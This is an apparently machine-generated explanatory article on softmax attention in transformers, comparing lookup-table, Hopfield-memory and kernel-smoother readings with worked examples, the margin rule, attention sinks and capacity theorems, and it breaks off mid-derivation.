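# Softmax attention as a lookup table, an associative memory and a kernel smoother

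## What attention computes, and three ways to describe it

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, use softmax attention to move information from one position in a text to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and current models still use essentially the same attention formula. Researchers have since described that formula in at least three ways: as a lookup in a table, as one step of an associative memory (a store that returns an item when given a partial or noisy cue), and as a kernel smoother (a statistical method that estimates a value by averaging nearby observations). All three descriptions give the same numerical results, but they differ in what counts as a mistake and in how many items they suggest a model can hold. It is much less clear whether any of them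 rules something out for a real model or just restates the formula in another field's vocabulary.

### The formula for one query

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer). The network then revises these vectors layer by layer. Most of the arithmetic in a layer handles each position separately, and only attention combines information from different positions.

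The unit that does the work is an attention head. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, with 64 entries in each query, key and value. To compute its output at one position, a head compares that position's query with the key of every visible position, turns the comparisons into weights, and returns the weighted average of the values. In a model that writes from left to right, the visible positions are the current one and all earlier ones. For a query q, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ:

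output = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(β q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β q·kⱼ)

Here q·kᵢ is the dot product, the sum of the entrywise products, which grows as the two vectors line up and as they get longer. The factor β is the inverse temperature, and β q·kᵢ is the logit. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights are all positive and sum to one.

Standard attention sets β to 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key. If the entries of q and k were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, so with 64 entries a typical unscaled logit would have a magnitude of about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that logits of that size make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from. Even with β fixed, training can sharpen the weights by lengthening the queries, since doubling the length of every query has the same effect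 as doubling β.

A small example has the query (1, 0) and three stored items. It is adapted from *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

| Item | Key | Value | Dot product with the query | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.99995 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (4, 1) | −1 | 0.09 | about 0.000000002 |

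At β = 10 the output is (1.00, 3.00), which is item 1's value to two decimals. At β = 1 it is (1.03, 2.09), which is not the value of any item. Item 1 gets only two thirds of the weight at this setting, even though its key equals the query exactly. Item 2 shows how a heatmap of attention weights can mislead. Its value is zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, but its weight of 0.24 pulls the output towards the origin by taking weight from the other items.

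### The same example, read three ways

An ordinary lookup table returns the value whose key equals the query, and fails if there is none. Looking up (1, 0) gives (1, 3), but looking up (0.9, 0.1) gives an error. Gradient descent cannot train a query through a function that jumps like this, so *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) replaces the test for equality with a graded similarity. This "soft" lookup is attention when keys and queries have length one. Separating keys from values is also useful in itself. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) compare keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject but doesn't explain it. On the lookup reading, the output at β = 10 is closer to an exact lookup than the output at β = 1.

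A Hopfield network is a memory that starts from a cue and updates its state until it settles, ideally on a stored pattern. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) constructed a version that uses the attention formula as its update, with the query as the state and the keys as the stored patterns. Its updates never increase an energy function. In the example, one update at β = 10 leaves the state (1, 0) almost unchanged. At β = 1, the first update moves it to (0.58, 0.24), and further updates bring it to about (0, 0.44), a blend of all three keys, whatever the starting point. The Hopfield description therefore allows the state to settle on a blend, which a plain lookup does not. A transformer layer stops after one update and returns separate values, whereas a Hopfield network returns the patterns themselves. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) accepts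 the match between one update and one attention layer as exact, but treats the further comparison of attractors and energy to memory in the cortex as a functional analogy.

*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes attention as a kernel smoother, a statistical method that predicts the output at a new input by averaging observed outputs, giving more weight to those with nearer inputs. The keys are the observed inputs, the values are the observed outputs, and the query is the new input. Because every vector in the example has length one, the weights are exactly those of a Gaussian centred on the query, with a bandwidth of 1/√β, which is 1 at β = 1 and about 0.32 at β = 10. To a statistician, (1.03, 2.09) is an estimate with a wide bandwidth rather than a failed retrieval, and if the stored values were noisy it might well be the better of the two outputs. The match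 to a Gaussian smoother is looser in trained heads, because vector lengths vary and, as Tsai and colleagues note, separate query and key matrices make the similarity asymmetric.

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) contrasts attention's stored keys and values, which the system discards after processing a text, with the long-term memory in a model's feed-forward weights. The temporary memory can be large. In one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 heads per layer, it holds about 1.6 million numbers for a text of 1,024 tokens, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*.

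### How a retrieval fails

Suppose the head ought to return item 1. It can miss in three ways, and they respond differently to a change of β.

Noise in the query can give the wrong item the most weight. If noise rotates the query by 50 degrees towards item 2's key, item 2 has the larger logit and takes 77% of the weight at β = 10. A larger β shifts even more weight to this wrong item. Gershman and colleagues note more generally that picking the single best match is ideal when there is no noise but fragile when there is some.

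Attention can blend several items. Rotating the query by 45 degrees puts it exactly between the two keys, so they get equal weight at every value of β. Here each gets half the weight (item 3 gets practically none), and the output is (0.5, 1.5).

Many weak competitors can also dilute the target. With the query back at (1, 0) and β still at 10, adding copies of item 2 until there are about 22,000 cuts item 1's weight to half the total, even though each copy has a tiny weight and item 1 still ranks first by a wide margin. The output is again (0.5, 1.5), as in the tie, so an observer can't tell from the output alone which of the two happened. Unlike in the tie, a larger β helps here, and at β = 20 item 1's weight is back above 99.99%. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) calls this effect dispersion.

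### The margin rule

Dilution follows a simple rule, and much of the later argument about capacity rests on it. Divide the top and bottom of the weight formula by the target's own exponential. The target's weight becomes 1/(1 + Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ)), where the margin Δⱼ is the target's logit minus competitor j's logit, and the sum runs over the competitors. Only the margins matter, so adding a constant to every logit changes nothing. If there are N items and the target beats each of the N − 1 others by the same Δ, then:

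weight of the target = 1 / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−Δ))

Solving for the margin that gives a weight p:

Δ = ln(N − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))

For a weight of 0.9 the last term is 2.2, so the head needs a margin of 6.9 + 2.2, or about 9.1, with 1,000 competitors and 13.8 + 2.2, or about 16.0, with a million. A thousandfold increase in competitors therefore raises the required logit margin by only 6.9. But if the margin stays fixed, a head that gives its target a weight of 0.9 among 1,000 competitors gives it 0.47 among 10,000 and less than 0.01 among a million.

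Real competitors do not all have the same score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves a version of the result for competitors whose scores are drawn independently from one distribution. The required score still grows as ln N, plus a constant equal to the logarithm of the average of exp(score). High scores contribute far more to that average than low ones. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the target needs 2 more units of margin over the average competitor than the equal-competitor formula gives.

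Margins of 9 or 16 are larger than the average gap between the largest and smallest logit in one test of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that this gap averaged 5.7 across the model's heads on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. No margin can exceed the gap, so a head with the average gap could not have put a weight of 0.9 on one token against 1,000 others.

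The margin is β times a gap in dot products, so how fast β must grow to supply it depends on where the keys lie. If the gap stays fixed, β must grow like ln N. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds the same growth for a geometric model of the keys, though when scores are modelled as independent Gaussians, β need only grow like the square root of ln N. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) get a steeper law in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*. They scatter keys uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, so adding more keys brings some closer to the query, and the nearest keys stand out only once β grows like N to the power 2/(d − 1). These results are all consistent with the margin rule, and they differ because they make different assumptions about the competing scores.

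### Capacity depends on the error allowed

Capacity is the number of items that a memory can hold and still retrieve within a stated error. A capacity figure means very little without its error criterion. By the margin rule, a head whose target always leads by 10 has unlimited capacity if success means that the target gets the largest weight. If the target must hold at least half the weight, the head can have about 22,000 competitors, and if it must hold at least 0.9, about 2,400.

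The older Hopfield literature has the same problem. Ramsauer and colleagues collect several classical results for a network with d units storing random patterns. For the same network with d = 1,000, the formulas give at most about 36 patterns if every pattern must be perfectly stable, at most about 72 if only one given pattern must be, and about 138 if small errors are acceptable.

### Identities and claims

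The match between attention and one Hopfield update is an algebraic identity, and so is the margin rule. Both hold for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. So no experiment on a trained model could count against them, and we cannot learn from them alone what a trained model does.

A theorem with conditions is more informative if those conditions hold. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that their network can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the dimension, when the patterns are placed at random on a sphere. Training is not guaranteed to place keys that way. In a related case, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) separates the assumptions under which attention computes a Bayesian posterior mean (the average of an unknown quantity, given the evidence) from the further assumptions under which the model predicts the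 next token well.

Unlike the attention formula, a claim about trained models can be refuted by measurement. The lookup reading roughly suggests one such claim, that each head needs only a few tokens. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, ran a relevant test on nine models. They kept only the largest attention weights at every head and position, set the rest to zero, and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Fairly small sets of tokens were often enough, but the required size differed a good deal between models and grew with the length of the text. Part of the required size was due to the removal method, since rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one could reduce it substantially. Overall, the results somewhat weaken the lookup reading.

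The readings are worth arguing about only when someone commits to them in this way. A head that spreads its weight over hundreds of tokens would count against a strict lookup, but a kernel smoother could fit it with a wider bandwidth. Because a description that can fit every result explains none of them, the question for each case, whether it is a derivation, a purpose-built network or a measurement in a language model, is what the reading would rule out.

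## Attention as a differentiable lookup table

The view of attention as a lookup is older than the transformer. In 2014 two research groups attached a memory to a neural network, and they read from it in different ways. The Neural Turing Machine of Graves, Wayne and Danihelka compared a query with every row of the memory, turned the similarities into weights with a softmax, and returned the weighted average of the rows. It could also shift its weights to neighbouring rows, so it addressed memory by position as well as by content. The Memory Networks of Weston, Chopra and Bordes stored sentences and picked the best-scoring one with an arg max, which returns the position of the largest number. No useful gradient passes through an arg max, so the training data had to label which stored sentences supported each answer. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues replaced the arg max with a softmax in *End-To-End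 Memory Networks* (2015), so they could train the model on questions and answers alone.

Later models separated keys from values. Miller and colleagues (2016) built key-value memory networks. For a fact about a film, the key might contain the film's title and the word "director", and the value might contain the director's name. Daniluk and colleagues (2017) split the vectors of a language model into key and value parts. The transformer, which appeared later that year, builds a new table for each head and each text.

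### How attention differs from a real table

A lookup table, which programmers call a dictionary, requires an exact match and returns just one value. Storing a second value under an existing key overwrites the first, and looking up a missing key returns "not found". Softmax attention differs on all of these points, as the earlier example shows. Its keys were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), with the values (1, 3), (0, 0) and (4, 1), and β is 10 here.

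| Case | Dictionary | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Query (0.9, 0.1), close to the first key | "not found" | (1.00, 3.00) |
| Query (1, 0), after storing a second value (5, 1) under the key (1, 0) | (5, 1) | (3, 2), the average of old and new |
| Query (0, −1), which matches no key | "not found" | (2.5, 2), the average of items 1 and 3 |

Attention averages the values of duplicate keys in proportion to how often each value occurs. If a text pairs a key with one value three times and with another value once, the output is three quarters of the first and one quarter of the second. This helps a model predict which word is likely to come next, but it doesn't help the model find the current value of a variable that a program has reassigned. A head can favour the latest entry only if the keys also reflect position, which they do in most current transformers.

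The most serious difference seems to be that attention can't return "not found". The output (2.5, 2) comes from a failed lookup, but later layers have no direct way to distinguish it from a real answer.

### Attention sinks as a learned "not found" entry

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head always returns some mixture of values. Its output can still be close to zero if one position has a value near zero and gets most of the weight whenever no other key matches. We can add such a position to the example by giving every query a third entry of 1, giving the three keys a third entry of 0, and adding a fourth item with key (0, 0, 0.5) and value (0, 0). Its logit is then 5 for every query. The unmatched query now puts 98.7% of its weight on the new item, and the output shrinks to about (0.03, 0.03). The query that matches item 1 still gives (0.99, 2.98). The fourth item acts as a threshold because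 another key needs a dot product above 0.5 to outweigh it.

Trained language models contain something very similar. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, often a beginning marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a position an attention sink, and some described the pattern in 2019 as "null attention" or a "no-op". Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that 78% of the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. Models can depend heavily on the sink. When the same researchers trained a small model with the marker always first and then removed it, the validation loss (a measure of prediction error) rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

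One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows how a "not found" entry might work. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the beginning marker. In an example that Barbero and colleagues measured, the value vector was shortest at the marker and longest at the apostrophe, so the head adds a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

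For this to work, the sink's key has to be nearly the same in every text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early layers treat it the same way whatever text follows. They give its vector a few extremely large entries, which appeared for over 98% of the vocabulary items tested in first position. The next normalisation step rescales the vector, which makes all its other entries tiny. What remains is almost identical whichever token comes first, so the sink is closer to a learned parameter than to a stored item.

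Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that at least one task requires a sink. Each sequence in the task contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the beginning marker, and at every other position it must output zero. As the worst-case error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, the weight that non-trigger positions place on the beginning marker must approach 1 in almost all sequences. The proof is by contradiction. If a fixed share of that weight fell on ordinary tokens instead, the output could be near zero only if the value matrix mapped those tokens to almost zero, but the same values have to supply the average at the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

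ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not normalise the weights to sum to one, can solve the task with no weight on the first token. Ran-Milo's small trained models behaved as the theorems predict. So the normalisation creates the need for a sink when a head has to output nothing. The theorems do not establish whether that need explains most sinks in large models.

Barbero and colleagues favour another explanation, which they call over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information across positions, so after many layers, or over a long text, the vectors of different tokens can become nearly alike. A head that attends to the first token adds very little, which slows this down. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change affected the other tokens much more if they had also removed the beginning marker. If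 over-mixing is the explanation, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks, and the researchers found both patterns. The share of sink heads was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 78% in the largest one. Models of about 120 million parameters formed almost no sinks when trained on 128 tokens at a time but many when trained on longer contexts.

Sun and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this. They trained 7-billion-parameter models and varied which positions counted towards the training loss. The share of heads with a sink was 42% when positions 1 to 256 counted and 46% when positions 1 to 4,096 did. It fell to 13% when they excluded everything before position 1,024, and to 1.2% when they excluded everything before position 2,048. If sinks mainly protected long texts from over-mixing, the models trained only on late positions should have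 had many of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink lets a head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. The two groups used very different model sizes and amounts of training, so their results may not directly conflict. But the drop is also hard to explain if a sink is purely a "not found" response, unless heads trained only on late positions nearly always find a match.

A head has little need for a sink if it has another way to return nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models predicted text slightly better. Sun and colleagues found that the gate has to respond to the context. Separate context-dependent gates for each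 head cut the share of sink heads to about 6%, while gates with fixed values left it above 40%. These results fit the "not found" account well, but a closed gate also stops mixing, so they don't distinguish it from the mixing account.

Two other proposals are narrower. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes first-token sinks to the rule that tokens cannot attend to later ones, which makes the first token visible to all the others but prevents it from receiving anything from them. This explains the sink's location better than its purpose. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries global information that shapes the output. Such a sink would return a default answer instead of nothing. In a text model, the first token cannot contain information about the text after it, so the default would have to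 be the same for all texts that begin with the same token.

The "not found" reading is convincing for the apostrophe head, but it remains one of several possible explanations for why most heads in a large model have a sink.

### A transformer with an exact table

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, September 2026) replaces the softmax with a literal dictionary lookup. Each head reduces every entry of its queries and keys to its sign, +1 or −1. A query then returns the value at the latest earlier position whose key matches it exactly, or zeros if none matches. When the model generates text, each head can therefore run on an ordinary dictionary, with one lookup and one insertion per token, and a repeated key overwrites its old value. With 64 entries per key, a head has 2⁶⁴ possible keys, far more than any text could use.

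Brösamle also proved that a transformer of this kind that can write out intermediate steps can simulate a word-RAM, a standard formal model of an ordinary computer. Conversely, a word-RAM can run the transformer with an amount of computation per token that does not grow with the length of the text.

The exact lookup has a worse version of the gradient problem that the arg max of 2014 had. Two random keys of 64 signs agree with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, and when Brösamle trained a 77-million-parameter language model with the exact rule from the start, no query ever matched a key. Successful training starts with a soft version of the rule, which moves backwards from the most recent position and gives each position a share of the remaining weight. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger its share. Training gradually raises the threshold for a match until only exact agreement passes,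 then sharpens the shares towards 0 and 1.

The main test was associative recall. A sequence lists n pairs of tokens, then a separator, then all the first tokens again in random order, and after each of these the model must give its partner. The models had two layers and one head per layer. After training only on sequences of 8 pairs, the exact-match models recalled more than 99.5% of 4,096 pairs. Softmax models of the same size also recalled nearly all of them, but they needed a curriculum that kept doubling the number of pairs up to 4,096. Softmax models trained directly on 4 pairs had not found the solution after 100,000 steps.

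A further experiment suggests that the exactness helps by keeping tiny weights off the wrong keys. Models that kept the soft substitute throughout, and also trained on 8 pairs, got at most 23% right at 4,096. When Brösamle set all their small attention weights to zero at test time, every model rose above 90%. The earlier failures were another form of dilution, in which many tiny weights on wrong keys left too little for the right one.

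Both kinds of model solve the task with the same two-step circuit, which interpretability researchers call an induction head. In the first layer, the second token of each pair attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity. In the second layer, a repeated first token attends to the position that holds this copy, which is the position of its partner. The lookup table therefore does not exist until an earlier layer has built its keys.

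The attention weights of the two kinds of model look very different, however. At 4,096 pairs, the second layer of the exact-match models put all its weight on the right partner more than 99% of the time. In the three softmax models, the second layer gave the right partner an average weight of 0.93, 0.84 and 0.69, and the first layer gave the right token 0.51, 0.59 and 1.00. All three still solved the task almost perfectly, so a softmax model can act as a reliable table even though none of its heads returns exactly one value. By the margin rule, a weight of 0.93 against at least 8,000 equal competitors requires a margin of about 11.6, well above the average logit range in Gemma 2B.

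Brösamle also gave each key four different partners in turn, which no model had seen in training. The exact-match models put 99.6% of their probability on the latest partner, as a dictionary would. The softmax models gave the latest partner 53% and the earliest 0.5%, whereas averaging the duplicates would have given each about a quarter, so position affected the result. Another 26% went to tokens that had never been partners of that key.

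Ordinary text is harder for the exact table. Brösamle trained language models that use it, with up to 834 million parameters. From 77 million upwards, they predicted text only as well as softmax models with 55 to 57% as many parameters. A model that kept the soft substitute with ordinary queries and keys did slightly better than softmax at the one size tested, so the preference for the latest match does not explain the gap. If most softmax heads were effectively exact lookups, replacing them with exact tables should have made predictions only a little worse. But part of the gap probably comes from the training method, which left 56 of the 576 heads in the largest model without a single match in Brösamle's test texts.

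### Finding the heads that look things up

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, describe two ways to look for attention heads that perform lookups in pretrained models. Under the original criterion of Wu and colleagues, a retrieval head is one that concentrates its attention on an earlier occurrence of a token as the model copies that token into its output. Fewer than 5% of heads typically qualify. A later method, QRHead, uses realistic long-context tasks and scores each head by how much attention flows from the question to the relevant passage. Ye and colleagues use this method to select 1 to 2% of all heads. In Alibaba's 36-layer Qwen3-8B, all the selected heads lie between layers 17 and 20.

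Attention heads selected on one task can also find relevant text in others. The QRHead heads were chosen using Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and Ye and colleagues used the same heads on quite different problems. One was a list of links in which each node on the correct path has exactly one successor, so every step is a table lookup. With long lists the model made many mistakes, even though these heads still ranked the right link near the top at most steps.

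We would expect heads chosen for copying to behave like lookups, so their small number is more informative. These tests would miss other kinds of lookup, such as the apostrophe head's, and the exact share depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Still, the strict lookup reading seems to describe a small specialised group of heads much better than it does a typical head.

### By content, by position, or both

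A dictionary lookup finds an entry by its key, regardless of the entry's position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether language models do the same. Each prompt lists facts and ends with a question about one of them, as in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The prevailing view was that models find the position of the relevant clause, here the second, and then retrieve the answer from that position. They considered two more mechanisms. The lexical mechanism finds the clause that contains the word in the question and returns the word paired with it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has already found.

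To separate the three, they copied a model's internal vector at the last token from a run on one prompt into a run on another. They did this at a middle layer, where the model has gathered what it needs for retrieval but has not yet fetched the answer. In one example, the receiving prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. Without copying, the model answers tea. The donor prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. After the copy, the receiving run should answer jam if the vector encodes "the second clause", ale if it encodes "Ann's partner", and pie if it points to pie.

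All three mechanisms appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Position dominated at the start and end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20 clauses, position alone accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring clauses.

Word order determined which of the other two mechanisms contributed. If the answer comes last in its clause, its vector can include information about the words before it, and the model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism. If the answer comes first, as "Ann" does in "Ann loves pie", its vector cannot include information about "pie", because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The model then relies on the pointer. Unlike a dictionary's keys, which can contain anything, a transformer's keys can contain information only from the current token and the text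 before it.

The reflexive mechanism needed a separate check, because copying a pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from copying the answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the donor's answer to "cod", a word that did not occur in the receiving prompt. When they copied the vector at the usual layer, the model did not answer "cod", so the vector must have held a pointer whose target was missing from the prompt. When they copied it one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model did answer "cod".

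They then fitted a simple formula to the small Gemma model's answers on lists of 20 clauses. The formula rates each candidate answer by adding a bell curve centred on the positional guess, a fixed bonus for the lexical candidate and another for the reflexive one. Its predicted answer probabilities scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement with the model. Position alone, treated as an exact index, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from giving every candidate equal probability. Narrowing the bell curve to a single position while keeping the other two terms gave 0.85. Each bonus picks out one entry, like a table lookup, while the bell curve behaves more like a kernel smoother over positions, with a bandwidth that is widest around the middle of the list.

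As the researchers added filler sentences between the clauses, up to about 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became vaguer for the first half of the list. They suggest this may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Models therefore look things up by both content and position, much as the Neural Turing Machine did by design. The interventions changed a whole vector rather than the output of one head, so the mixture describes the model's retrieval as a whole, and some individual heads might still use only one kind of lookup. One could keep the table reading by putting both the word and its position into the key, but with enough freedom in choosing keys, that reading would fit almost any result. The plain version, in which the key is just the word in the question, is testable, but it doesn't explain why these models'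 wrong answers cluster around the right position.

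## Attention as one step of a modern Hopfield network

A Hopfield network updates its state repeatedly until it stops changing, whereas a lookup ends when it returns a value. One of these updates can take the form of the attention formula, so theorems about how many patterns such a network can store, and how large its errors can be, might also apply to transformers. These theorems require conditions on the stored patterns, which matter a great deal at the size of a real attention head.

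### From the classical network to steeper energies

The physicist John Hopfield described the original network in 1982. It has d units, each with the value +1 or −1, and it stores N patterns x₁, …, x_N of the same form. The network keeps no list of these patterns. It adds them into a single d × d matrix, W = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and updates its state q by computing Wq and keeping only the sign of each entry. No update increases the energy

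E(q) = −½ Σᵢ (xᵢ·q)²

If the network stores just one pattern x, Wq is x multiplied by the number x·q. Any cue that agrees with x in more than half of its entries therefore becomes x in one update. A cue that agrees in fewer than half becomes −x, which has the same energy because squaring removes the sign.

Each additional stored pattern overlaps slightly with the cue by chance, and these overlaps add up to noise. With small errors allowed, the network can store up to about 0.138d random patterns, which gives the earlier figure of 138 for d = 1,000. A network with 64 units, the size of a key in the original transformer, can therefore store about 9.

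In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square in the energy with a higher power n. If d is 1,000, a pattern's dot product with itself is 1,000, and with a random other pattern it is typically about 32. Squaring makes the ratio between them 1,000 to 1, and a fourth power makes it a million to 1, so the right pattern can outweigh many more wrong ones. Capacity then grows in proportion to dⁿ⁻¹. In 2017 Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential, which raised the capacity for random binary patterns to 2^(d/2), or about 4 billion at d = 64. Ramsauer and colleagues note that every pattern is still a fixed point at that load, but the region from which the network can reach it shrinks to nothing. The network could therefore recognise an intact pattern but not repair a damaged one.

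The exponential network also lacks the compact matrix. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the number of memories cannot exceed the number of hidden neurons, and that the capacity formulas assume an unlimited supply of these neurons. Attention similarly needs one key per token. "Exponential capacity" therefore refers to how many patterns can coexist without interfering, not to how much space they take up.

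### The energy behind the softmax

Binary units have no useful gradients, so Ramsauer and colleagues needed an energy for continuous vectors. They took the logarithm of the exponential network's sum and added a quadratic term, which stops the state from growing without limit. With q as the state and the keys kᵢ as the stored patterns, the energy is

E(q) = ½|q|² − L(q) + constant, where L(q) = (1/β) ln Σᵢ exp(β kᵢ·q)

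The constant is (ln N)/β + ½M², where M is the length of the longest key. It keeps the energy from being negative and has no effect on the updates. If all keys have the same length, the energy is −1/β times the logarithm of an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each key, with a width of 1/√β. The energy is therefore low where keys lie close together. The width of the bumps is the same as the bandwidth in the kernel-smoother reading.

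The update follows from a general method called the concave-convex procedure. The quadratic term is convex (it curves upwards), and −L is concave (it curves downwards). Finding the minimum of such a sum directly is hard, so the procedure replaces the concave part with its tangent at the current state q₀. The slope of L at q₀ is

g = Σᵢ αᵢkᵢ, where the αᵢ are exactly the softmax weights of attention for the query q₀

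After the replacement, the part that depends on q is ½|q|² − g·q, which has its minimum at q = g. So the new state is g, the softmax-weighted average of the keys.

The energy can't rise in this step. A tangent to a concave function never lies below it, so the simplified function is at least as large as the true energy everywhere and equals it at q₀. Minimising the simplified function therefore gives a state whose true energy is no higher than at q₀. In the three-key example from earlier, at β = 1, the energy falls from 0.69 at the query (1, 0) to 0.51 after one update and 0.43 at the final blend. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (Lucibello and Mézard, 2023) describes the same update as gradient descent with a learning rate of one, since the gradient of the energy is q − g.

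Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the energy converges from any starting point and that the states approach stationary points, which can be minima or saddle points. If only finitely many stationary points have the final energy, the state converges to one of them.

To get attention, let the keys be kᵢ = W_K yᵢ and the query q = W_Q r, where yᵢ and r are token vectors, and set β = 1/√d. One update gives Σᵢ αᵢkᵢ. Multiplying this by a matrix W_V gives Σᵢ αᵢ W_V W_K yᵢ, which is attention with values computed from the keys. A transformer replaces the product W_V W_K with a single free matrix, so it computes values directly from the token vectors. A key has far fewer entries than a token vector, so a value computed from the key could contain only the information the key retains.

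Replacing the keys with values in the output limits how far the energy theorem applies to a transformer. The theorem concerns the weighted average of the keys, but the layer outputs an average of the values with the same weights, and the next layer compares new queries with new keys. The derivation therefore does not imply that any energy falls from one layer to the next.

### Three kinds of fixed point

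If a key is far enough from all the others, the network has a fixed point close to it, and retrieval succeeds when a nearby query converges to that point. The fixed point is never exactly on the key, because softmax gives every other key some weight.

At the other extreme, the network has only one fixed point, near the average of all the keys. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever β times the squared distance from the average to the farthest key is below 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-key example, it requires β below 0.9, but every query still converges to the same blend of keys at β = 1.

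Metastable states lie between these extremes and average a group of similar keys. Suppose we add a fourth key of length one to the example, 11.5 degrees from (1, 0) toward (0, 1). At β = 10, the query (1, 0) gives the two neighbouring keys weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and further updates move the state to their midpoint. The two keys have separate fixed points only when β exceeds about 100. In general, the theorem guarantees a metastable state if all keys in a group lie within 1/√β of their average and that average is far enough from every other key. Ramsauer and colleagues used these categories to classify the heads of BERT, an early Google language model.

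As in the kernel-smoother reading, such a blend is a failure only if the memory should return a single item.

### Retrieval in one step

The theorems on retrieval depend on the separation of a pattern, which is the gap between its dot product with itself and its largest dot product with another pattern:

Δᵢ = kᵢ·kᵢ − max over j ≠ i of kᵢ·kⱼ

If the query equals kᵢ, then βΔᵢ is the margin over the strongest competitor. Let f(q) be the state after one update, kᵢ* the fixed point near kᵢ, and r the larger of |q − kᵢ| and |kᵢ* − kᵢ|. The error after one update satisfies

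|f(q) − kᵢ| ≤ 2M (N − 1) exp(−β(Δᵢ − 2Mr))

The reasoning is similar to that behind the margin rule. Each of the N − 1 competitors has at most exp(−margin) of the weight, and moving all the weight to a wrong key would shift the output by at most 2M. An error in the query, or the offset of the fixed point, can reduce the separation by at most 2Mr.

A companion theorem compares the new state with the fixed point. One update multiplies the distance to kᵢ* by a factor of at most

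2βM² N(N − 1) exp(−β(Δᵢ − 2Mr))

so for a large enough separation a single update brings the state as close to the fixed point as one likes. If both distances in r are at most 1/(2βM), the fixed point itself lies within 2e(N − 1)M exp(−βΔᵢ) of the pattern. These results don't assume random patterns, but they do need the separation to be large. The "exponentially small" error in the abstract of Ramsauer and colleagues is exponential in βΔᵢ.

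Suppose d = 64, β = 1/8 and every key has length √63, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. A key's logit with itself is then 7.9. If 999 competitors all have a dot product of zero with it, the margin is also 7.9, and the theorem bounds the error at 76% of the key's length. The key actually loses 28% of the weight to its competitors. If the keys and queries are three times as long, the margin rises to 71 and the error practically disappears. A query error of 10% of the key's length can reduce the margin by up to 1.6 for the shorter keys and 14 for the longer ones.

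### Working out the capacity guarantee

The capacity theorem does assume random patterns, drawn independently and uniformly from a sphere of radius K√(d − 1). The number K is roughly the typical size of an entry. Ramsauer and colleagues count a pattern as stored if there is a sphere around it containing a single fixed point, every state in the sphere converges to that point, and the spheres of different patterns do not overlap. For a chosen failure probability p, define

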